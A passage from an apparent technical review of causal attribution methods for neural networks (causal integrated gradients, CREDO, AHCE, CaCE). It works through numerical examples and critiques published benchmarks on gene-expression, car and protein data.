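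These percentages can differ greatly from the shares for a single prediction. When C = 1, X = 2 and M = 3, the own parts of X and M contribute 5.2 of the 11, almost half, because this person has far more education than is typical for their status and a far higher job level than is typical for their status and education.

Saha and colleagues report that intrinsic contributions gave more intuitive and faithful explanations on synthetic and real data than existing methods for explaining a model as a whole. They estimate the contributions with a generative model and describe their framework as identifiable. Sun and colleagues object that a causal graph and recorded data do not generally determine the noise terms, as Zhao's random signs illustrate. Any such framework therefore needs assumptions about the form of the equations.

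Even with correct equations, intrinsic contributions are a poor guide to which variable to change. Wang and colleagues tested Shapley Flow on a chain of four variables, each an exact copy of the one before, with a model that uses only the last. All the variation begins with the first variable, so its intrinsic contribution is 100% and the last variable's is zero. But setting the last variable by hand would completely determine the output. Shapley Flow gives full credit to every arrow along the chain.

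## Causal integrated gradients: finding the regulators behind gene-expression predictions

Causal Shapley values and DAG-SHAP both require running the network on many combinations of features. That is manageable for the seven inputs of the bicycle model, but networks in biology often take the expression levels of thousands of genes (how much RNA a cell makes from each one) as input.

Mediated effects are especially important for genes. Some genes encode transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. A network that predicts the state of a cell may rely mostly on a regulator's target genes, because they follow that state more closely than the regulator does. Gradient methods then attribute the prediction to the targets. Bontonou, Haget and colleagues (2023) note in *Studying Limits of Explainability by Integrated Gradients for Gene Expression Models* that researchers often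 interpret the most highly attributed features as causes of the condition. A biologist who interpreted these attributions that way would study the targets and miss the regulator.

Suppose the expression of a target gene is T = 2R + noise, where R is the expression of its regulator, and the network computes f = 3T. In a cell with R = 1 and T = 2.5, the output is 7.5. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives all 7.5 to T and nothing to R. This is correct for the network, which does not use R, but 2 of the 2.5 units of T come from R. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that gives 6 to R and 1.5 to T.

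### Splitting the gradient with the chain rule

The causal version of integrated gradients treats each feature on the straight path from the baseline to the case as the sum of two terms:

xᵢ = cᵢ(causes of xᵢ) + hᵢ

Here cᵢ is the value we would expect from the feature's causes, and hᵢ is the feature's own part. At each step along the path, a feature changes partly because its causes have changed and partly because its own part has. The chain rule separates these changes and gives feature i a score with two terms:

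directᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ) × (dhᵢ/dα) dα

mediatedᵢ = Σⱼ ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xⱼ) × (∂cⱼ/∂xᵢ) × (dxᵢ/dα) dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the case, and the sum covers the features j that i directly causes. In the mediated term, we multiply the network's slope for j by the effect of i on j and by the change in i.

The analyst must supply the causal graph. A separate model, called the surrogate, learns to predict each feature from its causes, and its error (the residual) represents the part of the feature that those causes don't explain. The surrogate can be any differentiable model. The published version sums one flexible curve per cause, so it needs slopes only for the arrows in the graph.

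Causal integrated gradients divides each feature's ordinary integrated gradients score between the feature and its causes. Michiels and colleagues describe this as routing the integration path along the causal graph, but the causal and ordinary methods follow the same straight line, so the network receives the same inputs in both.

The scores therefore still add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, apart from a numerical error of about 0.2% or less in the synthetic tests. This holds even when the surrogate is poor, because the residual includes whatever the surrogate fails to predict, so a correct sum is not evidence that the method has divided the credit correctly.

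### The three-input example

For C = 1, X = 2 and M = 3, the ordinary scores are 3, 2 and 6. C has no causes in the graph, so its full score of 3 stays with C. C contributes 0.8 of X's value of 2, so 0.8 of X's score goes to C and 1.2 stays with X. M's own part is 1.4 of its value of 3, so 2.8 of M's score stays with M, 2 goes to X and 1.2 goes to C.

| Feature | Direct | Mediated | Score, basic version | Score, counting routes of two links |
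|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | 2 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| X | 1.2 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| M | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Sum | 7 | 4 | 11 | 11 |

The basic version follows mediated effects for only one link. M passes a credit of 2 to X because X = 2 raises M by 1, but 0.8 of X's value came from C, and the basic version doesn't pass the credit for that part on to C. X's score therefore combines a direct term based on the part of its value that didn't come from C with a mediated term based on its whole value. An extension follows routes of two links, which moves the remaining 0.8 of credit from X to C and makes the scores equal to those of DAG-SHAP.

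The limit on links matters more in a long cascade. In Wang and colleagues' chain of four copied variables, the basic version gives all the credit to the third variable, and the two-link version gives it all to the second. Only a three-link version would credit the first. The formula extends to any length, but the published program supports at most two links.

If the method follows every route, it is equivalent to applying integrated gradients to the features' own parts instead of to the features. This determines how it scores interactions. With the added X·M term, the output is 17 and the scores are 8.0 for C, 4.8 for X and 4.2 for M. M gets half of the 2.8 that its own part adds through the product, as it does in Shapley Flow.

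Causal integrated gradients can also give a nonzero score to a feature that hasn't moved from its baseline. Suppose C = 0, X = 2 and M = 0, so the linear network's output is 2. Ordinary integrated gradients gives 2 to X and 0 to M. The causal version gives 4 to X and −2 to M, because M is 1 lower than expected given X = 2.

Like causal Shapley values, the method drops the rule that a feature the network doesn't use must get zero, which is why the regulator in the opening example gets 6. Michiels and colleagues intend this and say the method is not meant for finding faults in a model.

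### Random graphs with a known answer

The only published tests so far appear to be the inventors' own. The first used artificial data with 100 to 1,000 features and a new random causal graph for each of five runs. Each feature with causes was computed from them using a linear function, a tanh function, or a function with an interaction between two causes, plus noise. The outcome was a random linear combination of 20% of the features, plus noise. The model being explained was a lasso regression, which is a linear model rather than a neural network.

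The benchmark for each feature was its conditional average treatment effect. This is the change in the model's expected output when we set that feature to its actual value instead of its baseline, given the actual values of the root features, which have no causes in the graph. Michiels and colleagues ranked the features by this effect and by each method's attributions, then measured the correlation between the rankings for 100 cases per run.

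For the root features, causal integrated gradients had a nearly perfect rank correlation with the true effects. Causal Shapley values did almost as well, while ordinary integrated gradients and conditional Shapley values did much worse. Causal integrated gradients also had the highest correlation across all features.

The definitions nearly guarantee the result for root features. A root feature's own part is its whole value, so if all relations are linear and the method follows every route, its score equals its conditional effect. In the three-input example, both are 5.8 for C. The two measures differ for features further down because the conditional effect includes the whole change in a feature, while the attribution includes only the feature's own part. The conditional effects of X and M are 4 and 6, so M ranks first by conditional effect. Ordinary integrated gradients gives the same ranking,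 but both versions of the causal method rank C first.

In the experiment, the outcome depended directly on only a fifth of the features. Ordinary integrated gradients assigns zero to any feature the model doesn't use, however strongly that feature affects the others. This put the method at a disadvantage that it doesn't have in the three-input example.

The main results also used the true equations for the features, which an analyst would not normally have. Replacing them with a learned surrogate, given only the correct graph, made little difference.

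### Running time

On this benchmark, Michiels and colleagues report that their method took minutes to run, while causal Shapley values took hours. They could not compute exact Shapley values for so many features, so they approximated them using 10 random orders and 50 reference cases. For 464 or more features, they used only 4 orders and 10 reference cases. Some of the small difference in accuracy between the two methods may therefore be sampling noise.

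In the worst case, the computation either method needs grows with the square of the number of features. If each feature has only a few causes, the computation for causal integrated gradients grows in proportion to the number of features. The gene networks in the other two experiments were like this, averaging just over three links per gene. Michiels and colleagues left causal Shapley values out of those experiments because they considered them computationally infeasible, so they did not measure how the two methods compare at that size.

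On the real cells, with 6,941 genes, training the surrogate took 1.8 hours and explaining 5,090 cells took another 2.0 hours, or about 1.4 seconds per cell. On the simulated cells, the most accurate version took 29 minutes in total.

A variant called causal expected gradients averages the scores over many baselines, so the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary choice. With 100 baselines, it took 18.8 hours on the simulated cells. It was also less accurate on the random graphs, where it used the same 100 points per case but spread them over 10 baselines. The program estimates how a feature's own part changes from one point to the next, so fewer points on each path make the estimate worse.

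### Simulated cells

The second experiment used Dyngen, a program that simulates gene expression in single cells. The simulated cells developed along a single path, driven by a backbone of transcription factors. Each of the five data sets began with 10,000 cells and 2,548 genes, of which 48 were transcription factors, 2,000 were targets and 500 were housekeeping genes with no role in development. After the data were filtered, a network with three hidden layers learned to predict how far along the path each cell was.

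Michiels and colleagues gave their method, causal integrated gradients, the true regulatory network and measured how high it ranked the backbone transcription factors. It scored 97.8 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. It did better when the surrogate used flexible curves rather than straight lines, and better with two links than with one. The best of the other methods was the partition explainer from the SHAP package, which groups correlated genes but has no information about what causes what.

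None of the other methods had access to the graph, so the comparison can't separate the value of the method from the value of the graph. A useful control would have been to rank genes using the graph alone, for example by their number of targets.

Michiels and colleagues address this concern with another test. The graph is the same for every cell, but different transcription factors drive different stages of development. For the cells in each of six transitions, they checked whether the factors that drive that transition ranked above the other genes. Causal integrated gradients passed the test for all six transitions, DeepSHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks) for two, and ordinary integrated gradients for none.

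This rules out a ranking that depends only on the graph, but not one that also depends on each gene's expression. With a zero baseline, the scores scale with expression, so a transcription factor that is active during a transition could rank highly in the transitioning cells even if the network had learned little about it. Repeating the test with an untrained network would show how much of the result depends on training.

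They also damaged the graph on purpose. The table shows the scores after changes to the part that contains the backbone.

| Share of arrows | Removed | Reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows did the most harm and false ones did little. Michiels and colleagues suggest that the surrogate learns a weight near zero for a false arrow because there is no real relation along it. This explanation works for arrows added at random, but a database of real genes is more likely to contain false arrows between genes that rise and fall together. The surrogate would give those arrows a substantial weight if the shared cause were missing from the graph.

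### Cells treated with interferon-β

The third experiment used real blood cells from eight patients with lupus. Some of the cells had been exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein that triggers antiviral defences. A network with one hidden layer of 25 units learned to tell exposed cells from controls.

Nobody knows the true causal graph for these genes, so Michiels and colleagues built a graph from OmniPath, a database of published interactions. They kept the better-supported arrows and removed 399 that formed cycles, since the method can't represent genes that regulate each other in a loop. The graph had 11,737 arrows among 3,792 genes. The other 3,149 genes had no arrows, so their scores are the same as in ordinary integrated gradients.

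To check the results, they used SCENIC, a program that infers regulatory networks from expression data and known DNA-binding patterns. For each cell type, they ranked the genes by how much their attributions differed between exposed and control cells. They then tested whether the transcription factors that SCENIC identified as responding to interferon ranked above the other genes. The enrichment score was two to three times as high for causal integrated gradients as for DeepSHAP or ordinary integrated gradients. Neither of the other two methods placed more of these factors among its top five or ten genes than expected by chance.

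However, the test compares the responding transcription factors with all other genes, most of which are not transcription factors. A method that gives more credit to all regulators would do well on it even if it couldn't distinguish the ones that respond to interferon. Comparing responding with non-responding transcription factors would be more informative.

Checking the top genes for differential expression, meaning a change in a gene's average expression after exposure, reversed the ranking of the methods. Depending on the cell type, 94% to 100% of the top ten genes from DeepSHAP and ordinary integrated gradients were differentially expressed, compared with 34% to 52% for causal integrated gradients. Michiels and colleagues explain that upstream regulators rarely show large changes in expression themselves. This is plausible, but a method that ranked the genes less well would also produce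 lower figures.

They also looked for known biological pathways among the top 100 genes that only one method selected. The genes from causal integrated gradients were significantly associated with several immune pathways, including the interferon response. Many of these associations depend on the same few transcription factors, such as JUN, FOS and MYC, each of which belongs to several pathways.

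*Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing* (Grundy, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about this kind of evidence. Grundy trained a network to recognize 33 types of tumour from 60,660 gene features. Its most highly attributed genes were associated with known expression signatures, but so were the top-ranked genes from untrained networks and the genes with the highest average expression. A replacement test did distinguish the trained network's genes from the others. Replacing its top ten genes for each tumour type reduced its classification margin by about 29, compared with 20 for the untrained network's genes and 17 for the most highly expressed ones.

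That replacement test would not suit causal integrated gradients, which deliberately credits genes that the network may not read. The equivalent test is to alter the regulator in living cells and measure the effect on its targets. Michiels and colleagues say their scores are for choosing candidates for such experiments and are not definitive causal claims.

Undetected genes may also affect the scores. The median cell in this data set had detectable RNA from only about 500 genes. If a target's measured value and its baseline are both zero, the target contributes nothing to the prediction. The method can still give the regulator positive credit and the target an equal negative score, as it did for X and M when M stayed at 0. Some regulators in the graph have several hundred targets, so they could accumulate credit through many undetected genes.

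### Additive noise and hidden common causes

The method assumes that each feature is the sum of its causes' contribution and a part of its own. In Zhao's example of random signs, the expected value of X₂ does not depend on X₁, so X₁ gets no credit even if X₂ is X₁ multiplied by another random sign.

The published surrogate adds up the contributions of different causes, so it also misses interactions between them. On artificial data, the resulting errors varied with the missing interaction, but the typical error was about 29% of the mediated effect, the same as for features with purely linear causes. Leaving one of a feature's two causes out of the graph raised the typical error to 74% with an interaction and 79% without one. A better surrogate can capture the interactions, but it can't correct for a cause that is missing from the graph.

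The three-input example shows how a missing common cause distorts the scores. If the graph leaves out the arrows from C to X and M, but the network still takes C as an input, the surrogate predicts M from X alone and learns a slope of 0.98 instead of 0.5.

| Feature | Correct graph, two links | Arrows from C left out |
|---|---|---|
| C | 5.8 | 3 |
| X | 2.4 | 5.92 |
| M | 2.8 | 2.08 |
| Sum | 11 | 11 |

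X now appears to be the most important feature, and the sum does not reveal the problem. Michiels and colleagues write that the effect of an unmodelled confounder goes into the residual and therefore into the feature's direct term. X's direct term does rise, from 1.2 to 2, but M's falls because the surrogate attributes part of C's effect on M to X.

In the interferon experiment, interferon-β is a common cause of this kind. It changes the expression of many regulators and targets at once, but it isn't in the graph of genes. If the surrogate learns from exposed and control cells together, a regulator that only responds to interferon alongside the genes the network relies on most will appear to drive them. A high score is still useful for finding genes that take part in the response, but it is weak evidence that they control it. Including exposure as a cause of the genes when training the surrogate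 would remove this particular confounder.

When no database exists, an alternative is to learn the graph from the data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this with the PC algorithm, which uses statistical tests of independence to decide which features to connect. However, the standard PC algorithm also assumes no hidden common causes.

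## Networks trained with links between their inputs: the AHCE and CREDO methods

Causal Shapley values, DAG-SHAP and causal integrated gradients explain a network after it has been trained, so they can reveal a fault in the network but not fix it. In the earlier example where income depends only on status, a network trained on education alone gives education a weight of 2.4, and a correct explanation of that network reports 2.4. Someone who knows that education has no effect on income in this example would want a different network.

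Two methods instead change how the network is trained. CREDO (causal regularization using domain priors) pushes the effect of an input towards a shape that an expert supplies. AHCE (ante-hoc causal explanations) adds trainable links between the inputs, so that changing one input also changes the inputs it causes. Vineeth Balasubramanian co-authored both and also worked on the 2019 average causal effect method.

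### Training towards a known effect

In *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2022) argue that a network trained only to predict well uses any correlation that helps, while experts often know how some inputs affect the outcome. Their method, CREDO, adds that knowledge to the training loss. They define an input's controlled direct, natural direct and total effects on the network's output, treating all the other inputs as the mediator.

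The training penalty uses the slope of an effect. For the controlled direct effect this is the ordinary gradient of the network, because the term for the reference value x₀ is a constant and drops out. The expert supplies a curve g for the effect of input i, and the program compares the two slopes in every training case:

penalty = average over cases of max(0, |∂f/∂xᵢ − g′(xᵢ)| − ε)

The margin ε allows small deviations. Training minimizes the prediction loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how strongly the prior counts. The curve g is flat if the input should have no effect, and a rising line if it should have a steady positive effect.

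Suppose we give the education-only network a prior of zero, with ε = 0. If w is the weight on education, the mean squared error is 9 − 4.8w + w² plus a constant for the noise in income, and the penalty adds λ|w|. The weight that minimizes the total is 2.4 − λ/2 for λ up to 4.8, and zero for any larger λ. Setting λ = 2, for example, lowers the weight from 2.4 to 1.4. As λ increases from 0 to 4.8, the error excluding the noise rises from 3.24 to 9.

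That loss of accuracy could be worth accepting if the network will be used where schooling is unrelated to status. There, the original network would have an error of 9 + 5.76 = 14.76, because its education term only adds noise, while the network with a weight of zero would still have an error of 9. If the training records include status, however, least squares already gives education a weight near zero once there are enough cases, so the prior adds little. CREDO therefore helps most when the training data are misleading or scarce and the expert is right, since the penalty enforces a wrong prior just as firmly.

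For a prior on the total effect, the slope has to include the response of the other inputs:

∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ (∂f/∂xⱼ) × (dxⱼ/dxᵢ)

In the three-input example, this is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 for X. The network does not provide the 0.5, so *Causal Regularization Using Domain Priors* (2021), an earlier version of the work, obtains it from separate regression models of the mediators.

Kancheti and colleagues tested CREDO on twelve benchmark data sets, including simulated data on Sangiovese grapes, the COMPAS records used to predict reoffending, the fuel consumption of cars, and Boston house prices. They report that networks trained with CREDO followed the priors without losing accuracy and predicted better than ordinary networks when the inputs were noisy.

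Reddy and colleagues later published less favourable accuracy figures. On the car data, the prediction error was 0.008 for an ordinary network and 0.016 for a CREDO network. With CREDO, accuracy fell from 85.09% to 84.09% on simulated lung disease data and rose from 81.55% to 81.69% on protein data. The researchers say that performance did not differ significantly between the methods. This is fair for the two classification tasks but hard to accept for the car data, where the error doubled, even though both errors are small.

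### Adding links between the inputs

CREDO can use a total effect as a target, but it doesn't measure the mediated part separately. Reddy and colleagues designed AHCE to do this. The method takes a causal graph of the inputs and, for every input with causes in the graph, adds a small function that predicts the input from those causes. These functions form "layer 0", which sits before the usual layers. In the three-input example, layer 0 contains a function that predicts X from C and another that predicts M from X and C. The functions can be linear regressions or small networks. Analysts who know only part of the graph can add just the links they know, but the method then captures only the mediated effects that use those links.

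Each pass through the training data has two phases. In the first, the program freezes layer 0 and trains the other layers on the recorded inputs, as in ordinary training. In the second, it takes only the inputs without causes from the records. It computes the others with layer 0, working in causal order, and trains all the layers together to minimize

loss = prediction error on the derived inputs + λ × Σ (recorded value − derived value)²

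(The printed pseudocode overwrites the recorded values before it computes the penalty. Read literally, this would make the penalty zero every time, but the text makes the intention clear.)

For the person with C = 1, X = 2 and M = 3, the network receives C = 1, X = 0.8 and M = 1 in the second phase, so with the correct weights it outputs 5.8 instead of 11. The missing 5.2 comes from the own parts of X and M. These average to zero across all the people with C = 1, so in a linear network the same weights fit best in both phases.

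The two training phases can favour different weights if inputs interact. With the added X·M term, the average output for people with a given C is 0.18 higher than the output for their derived inputs, because X's own part also raises M. The first phase fits the function correctly, and the second raises the function's output to close this gap. Reddy and colleagues found that both phases converged without oscillating, which suggests that training is stable but does not show that it reaches the correct function.

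A second difficulty affects the mediated effect itself. If the program predicts M from the derived value of X, as the description of the second phase suggests, then X is always exactly 0.8C, and its influence on M can't be estimated separately from C's. Coefficients of 0.5 for X and 0.6 for C give every person the same derived M as coefficients of 0 and 1, but moving X from 0 to 2 has a mediated effect of 2 with the first pair and none with the second. It is better to predict M from the recorded X, which varies among people with the same C and so avoids the problem.

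### From the trained links to direct and mediated effects

AHCE uses Pearl's natural direct and indirect effects, with the children of X, meaning the inputs that X directly causes, as the mediators. These effects combine one value of X with the values its children would have under another, so the program has to keep two values of X, one that it enters into the usual layers and one that it passes to the children through layer 0. It estimates each average in four steps:

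1. It sets X's entry in a vector of input means to the value for the usual layers.
2. It computes the mean of each child from layer 0, using the value that X passes on.
3. It leaves every other input at its ordinary mean.
4. It computes the covariances that the inputs have under this intervention.

The means and covariances then go into the Taylor formula from the 2019 method. The table shows the calculation when X moves from 0 to 2.

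| Average to compute | X in the usual layers | X passed to M | Mean of M | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| For the direct effect | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| For the mediated effect | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The direct and mediated effects are both 2, as they should be.

The calculation is slow for networks that read long sequences, because a change at one moment alters the inputs at later ones. Reddy and colleagues speed it up by storing the means and covariances for the training cases in advance and looking up the most similar case when they need an explanation. For a network that detects a parking brake left on during a simulated take-off, the original Taylor calculation took 64.5 minutes, and the lookup reduced this to 21.5. Adding a simpler approximation of the curvature reduced it to a fraction of a second. The lookup loses some precision, depending on how closely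 the stored case matches the new one.

### Results on total effects

Reddy and colleagues compared AHCE with four other methods on one synthetic data set and three well-known ones. They computed the true total effects with the adjustment formula and measured each method's root mean squared error against them. They used separate networks for CREDO and AHCE, and applied the other three methods to an ordinary network. The table shows the errors averaged over the input features.

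| Data | Integrated gradients | Average causal effect (2019) | Causal Shapley values | CREDO | AHCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Auto-MPG | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Lung Cancer | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Sachs | 1.05 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 1.05 | 0.22 |

AHCE has the lowest average each time, but the averages hide a lot.

The synthetic data set has three inputs. W is uniform between 0 and 1, Z is W/2 plus noise, X is −W − Z plus noise, and the outcome is X³ + log(Z²) plus noise. W affects the outcome only through Z and X. The 2019 method ignores mediated effects, yet its error was 0.09 for W and 0.11 for X, which has only a direct effect. Leaving out mediated effects evidently does not increase the error very much on this benchmark. AHCE lowered the error for W to 0.04 but did about as well as the 2019 method on Z and X.

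The Auto-MPG data describe 392 cars, and the task is to predict their fuel economy from cylinders, displacement, weight, horsepower and acceleration. AHCE's lead over the 2019 method comes entirely from the number of cylinders, where AHCE's error was 0.01 and the 2019 method's was 0.13. The 2019 method had a slightly lower average error on the other four inputs, 0.078 against 0.085.

Nobody knows the true causal graph for these cars. Reddy and colleagues drew one from general knowledge and then asked GPT-3.5, a language model, whether each arrow was correct. They used this graph both in AHCE and as the available causal knowledge in the evaluation, so a low error means that the method reproduced the consequences of their graph. GPT-3.5 was presumably trained on a lot of text about engines and may well catch an absurd arrow, but asking about the arrows in the graph does not test the omissions,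 which are the stronger assumptions.

The Lung Cancer data are simulated from a known graph. The inputs include smoking, bronchitis and a visit to Asia, and the output is shortness of breath. AHCE's average error was 0.54, which is 0.02 lower than that of causal Shapley values, but it varied by 0.33 between runs, so the difference is too small to show that AHCE is more accurate. AHCE was the most accurate of the five methods for only two of the seven inputs, smoking and tuberculosis.

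AHCE had its best result on the Sachs data, which record the levels of 11 proteins in a signalling network inside human cells. The task is to predict the level of one of them, Akt. CREDO and integrated gradients both had very large errors for PKA and Erk, the two proteins that directly affect Akt in the graph. AHCE and causal Shapley values had much smaller errors for these two. Causal Shapley values had a lower error than AHCE for PKA (0.46 compared with 0.65), and the two methods had nearly equal errors for Erk. AHCE's advantage over causal Shapley values came mostly from Jnk and P38, which do not affect Akt. Its errors for these proteins were 0.01 and 0.02, compared with 0.25 and 0.31 for causal Shapley values.

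### A benchmark that Shapley values cannot pass

In the three-input example, the causal Shapley value of X is 2.47 and its total effect is 4. This benchmark would count the difference of 1.53 as an error, even if the Shapley value were computed exactly. Reddy and colleagues explain the mismatch in their appendix but still score causal Shapley values against total effects. The figure of 0.26 on the synthetic data therefore combines the difference between the definitions with any inaccuracy in the estimates.

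A fairer comparison would have used the same software, with the same graph and an ordinary network, to estimate the quantity being measured. The first step in computing the causal Shapley value of X is to compute v({X}), the average output when someone sets only X. Subtracting the baseline output gives X's total effect, which is exactly 4 in the example.

Integrated gradients and the 2019 method are at a similar disadvantage because they were built to measure direct effects. Their errors are useful for showing what a user would get wrong by reading their attributions as total effects, but they are little evidence of how good the methods are.

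### The mediated effects alone

AHCE is meant mainly to measure mediated effects, and Reddy and colleagues tested these separately on the synthetic data. AHCE and causal Shapley values performed about equally. AHCE had a slightly lower average root mean squared error (1.67 versus 1.72) but a slightly higher Fréchet distance (2.86 versus 2.80), which compares the shapes of the true and estimated curves. Lower is better on both measures.

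AHCE's small lead in the first measure comes from W, for which its error was 3.09, compared with 3.26 for causal Shapley values. Causal Shapley values were slightly more accurate for Z (1.82 against 1.89), but AHCE was more accurate by the same amount for X (0.02 against 0.09), although X has no mediated effect. On the Fréchet distance, causal Shapley values did better for W (4.52 against 4.74).

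The result for W is hard to reconcile with the earlier one. W has only a mediated effect, so its mediated and total effects are equal, but AHCE's error for W is 0.04 in the table of total effects and 3.09 in the table of mediated effects. The tables may use different units, but that alone would not explain the discrepancy, because a change of units would multiply every method's error by the same factor. AHCE's error is about 77 times larger in the second table, while that of causal Shapley values is about 14 times larger. The AHCE network may have given W a direct effect that it should not have, which cancelled most of the mistake in the mediated effect. The total would then be nearly right even though the division between the two routes was wrong. If so, the good results on total effects are little evidence that AHCE can separate direct from mediated effects.

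For the other three data sets, Reddy and colleagues tested only total effects because they had no equations from which to compute true mediated effects.

### Whether the links have to be inside the network

Reddy and colleagues hypothesize that an input's mediated effect is identifiable in a network if and only if the network has links from that input to the inputs it causes. This is true if we count only effects within the network. In an ordinary network, changing one input does not change another, so the mediated effect is zero.

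An analyst need not retrain the network to measure mediated effects in the world. In the three-input example, one could fit M on X and C by ordinary regression and enter the predicted values of M into a network that is already trained. This would again give a direct effect of 2 and a mediated effect of 2. Michiels and colleagues do something similar with their surrogate, and Saha and colleagues attach a generative model of the inputs to a trained network.

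The same approach works for a different kind of explanation. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) looks for the smallest set of features responsible for a classification. A set is a cause if changing its features would flip the output, possibly with some other features held at their actual values. In one example, a bank's network classifies an applicant as high risk. The applicant has high expenses, unsecured debt and a guarantor, but not a high income or negative cash flow. If the features are independent, every minimal cause contains two of them, for example income and expenses. But the paper's equations, which are separate from the network, make expenses depend on income. Raising income then lowers expenses too, so with cash flow held at its actual value, income alone is a cause.

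Reddy and colleagues tested what the links contribute by removing them, which raised the average error on the synthetic data from 0.06 to 0.08 and the error for W from 0.04 to 0.08. This shows that causal knowledge helps, but not that it has to be in the network. A comparison with an ordinary network combined with separate regressions for Z and X would have tested that.

Putting the links inside the network is practical because the network and its model of the inputs come as a single object, but it makes faults harder to locate. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts a patient's health from age and the dose of a medicine, where age affects the dose. If the mediated effect of age is near zero, they conclude that the model has not learned the correct relationships. But the usual layers may be ignoring the dose, or layer 0 may have failed to predict the dose from age.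 Only the first fault would affect a prediction when all the inputs are recorded.

### Effects that pass through a grandchild

The third step of the estimation leaves every input that is not a child of X at its ordinary mean. This is correct for X's causes and for inputs unrelated to X, but wrong for inputs that X affects only through other inputs.

The problem does not appear in the three-input example because C is a direct cause of both X and M. Suppose instead that C affects M only through X, so that M = 0.5X plus noise. Raising C by 1 raises X by 0.8 and M by 0.4, and the mediated effect is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. AHCE would update X but keep M at its mean, which gives 0.8, half the correct answer. The error comes from the estimation procedure, not from the definition of the mediated effect, which fixes only the children and lets later inputs respond to them. Extending the second step to all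 the descendants of X would remove the error.

The basic version of causal integrated gradients has a similar limit. The synthetic test of AHCE could not have revealed the error because W directly causes both other inputs. The Lung Cancer graph contains longer routes. A visit to Asia affects tuberculosis, which affects a combined input recording whether the patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer. Of these three, only the combined input directly affects breathing. One of the two routes from smoking also passes through the combined input. AHCE can still give smoking and the visit some effect by these routes if the network's output depends directly on tuberculosis and lung cancer, as it may because together they determine the combined input.

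### Adding direct and mediated effects

Reddy and colleagues describe the total effect as equal to the sum of the direct and mediated effects, but this equality does not hold when an input interacts with its own mediator, as in the network with the X·M term.

The issue does not arise in most of their tests with known equations or a known graph. In the synthetic data, the terms for X and Z are added, so Z's direct effect doesn't depend on X. In the Lung Cancer graph, no input has both a direct and a mediated effect on breathing. In the Sachs data, PKA has both, since it affects Akt directly and through Erk. A user of AHCE who needs the total effect should compute it with a single intervention in which X has its new value everywhere, and then compare it with the sum, since the difference is the interaction.

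### Hidden confounders among the inputs

AHCE and the framework of Saha and colleagues both assume that the causal graph has no hidden confounders. This assumption is harmless for the step from the inputs to the output, because only the inputs can cause a model's prediction, as *Modeling and Discovering Direct Causes for Predictive Models* (2024) also points out. The assumption matters for the links that AHCE adds between inputs, because X and M are facts about people and an unrecorded variable can affect both.

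Suppose income follows the formula X + 2M + 3C, but the records do not include C. A linear network trained on X and M gives them weights of 1.73 and 3.71, because each weight includes part of C's effect. The learned slope from X to M is 0.98 instead of 0.5.

| Effect per unit of X | Direct | Mediated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On actual income | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| On the network's output, if M responds as in the world | 1.73 | 1.85 | 3.58 |
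| On the network's output, as AHCE would report it | 1.73 | 3.63 | 5.36 |

The total effect from AHCE would be 5.36, which equals the slope from a simple regression of income on X and includes the association through the backdoor paths via C. The direct and mediated effects that AHCE presents as causal are therefore two parts of a confounded association. Both training phases would run without problems, because these weights and this slope give the best predictions from the available records.

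CREDO could correct part of this, since an expert's prior can come from outside the data. A prior of 1 for the direct effect would push the weight of X below 1.73. A prior of 2 for the total effect would help less, because the penalty would still use the slope of 0.98 for M.

Model year is probably such a confounder in the car data. The original Auto-MPG records include it, from 1970 to 1982, but Reddy and colleagues did not use it as one of their five inputs. Over those years American manufacturers responded to the oil crises by making cars lighter and less powerful, and also improved fuel economy in other ways. Some of the effect attributed to weight and horsepower may therefore be due to model year.

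## Image and text classifiers trained on confounded concepts

Education, temperature and the expression of a gene can each be a single number in a network's input. An image classifier receives thousands of pixels and a text classifier receives words, but people usually want to know the effects of concepts, such as the colour of an object or the mention of a topic. A concept has no single input value that an analyst could overwrite. To find the effect of a bicycle on an image classifier's output, someone has to produce the same street scene with and without the bicycle.

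It takes less work to compare pictures that contain bicycles with pictures that don't, but this brings confounding back. Streets with bicycles also tend to have cars, so the estimated effect of bicycles includes the effect of cars.

### The effect of a concept on the output

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, describe an image as the product of its concepts. Each concept C₀, C₁, …, Cₖ is either present (1) or absent (0), and some of them tend to occur together. A generating process g turns the concepts and random noise into an image I, which the classifier f reads. The causal concept effect (CaCE) of C₀ is

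CaCE(C₀) = E[ f(I) | do(C₀ = 1) ] − E[ f(I) | do(C₀ = 0) ]

This has the same form as the average causal effect of an input, but it also depends on g. For example, pasting a cut-out of a car onto every picture may have a different effect from photographing the street with a car parked in it.

The intervention changes C₀ and leaves every other concept unchanged, so CaCE is a direct effect. Suppose that C, X and M in the three-input example were qualities that a classifier reads perfectly from a CV, and its output were still X + 2M + 3C. The CaCE of X would be its direct effect of 1 per unit, not its total effect of 2. Goyal and colleagues note that changing one concept alone may be impossible, for example when two concepts exclude each other.

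### When a concept correlates with the class

Goyal and colleagues built three image collections in which they could change a concept exactly, so they knew its true effect. In the simplest, each image shows a single bar. The class is the bar's orientation, horizontal or vertical, and the concept is its color, red or green. Another collection has photographs of bathrooms and showers, some with the same object pasted on. In both, they varied how often the concept appeared in each class and trained a new classifier for each setting.

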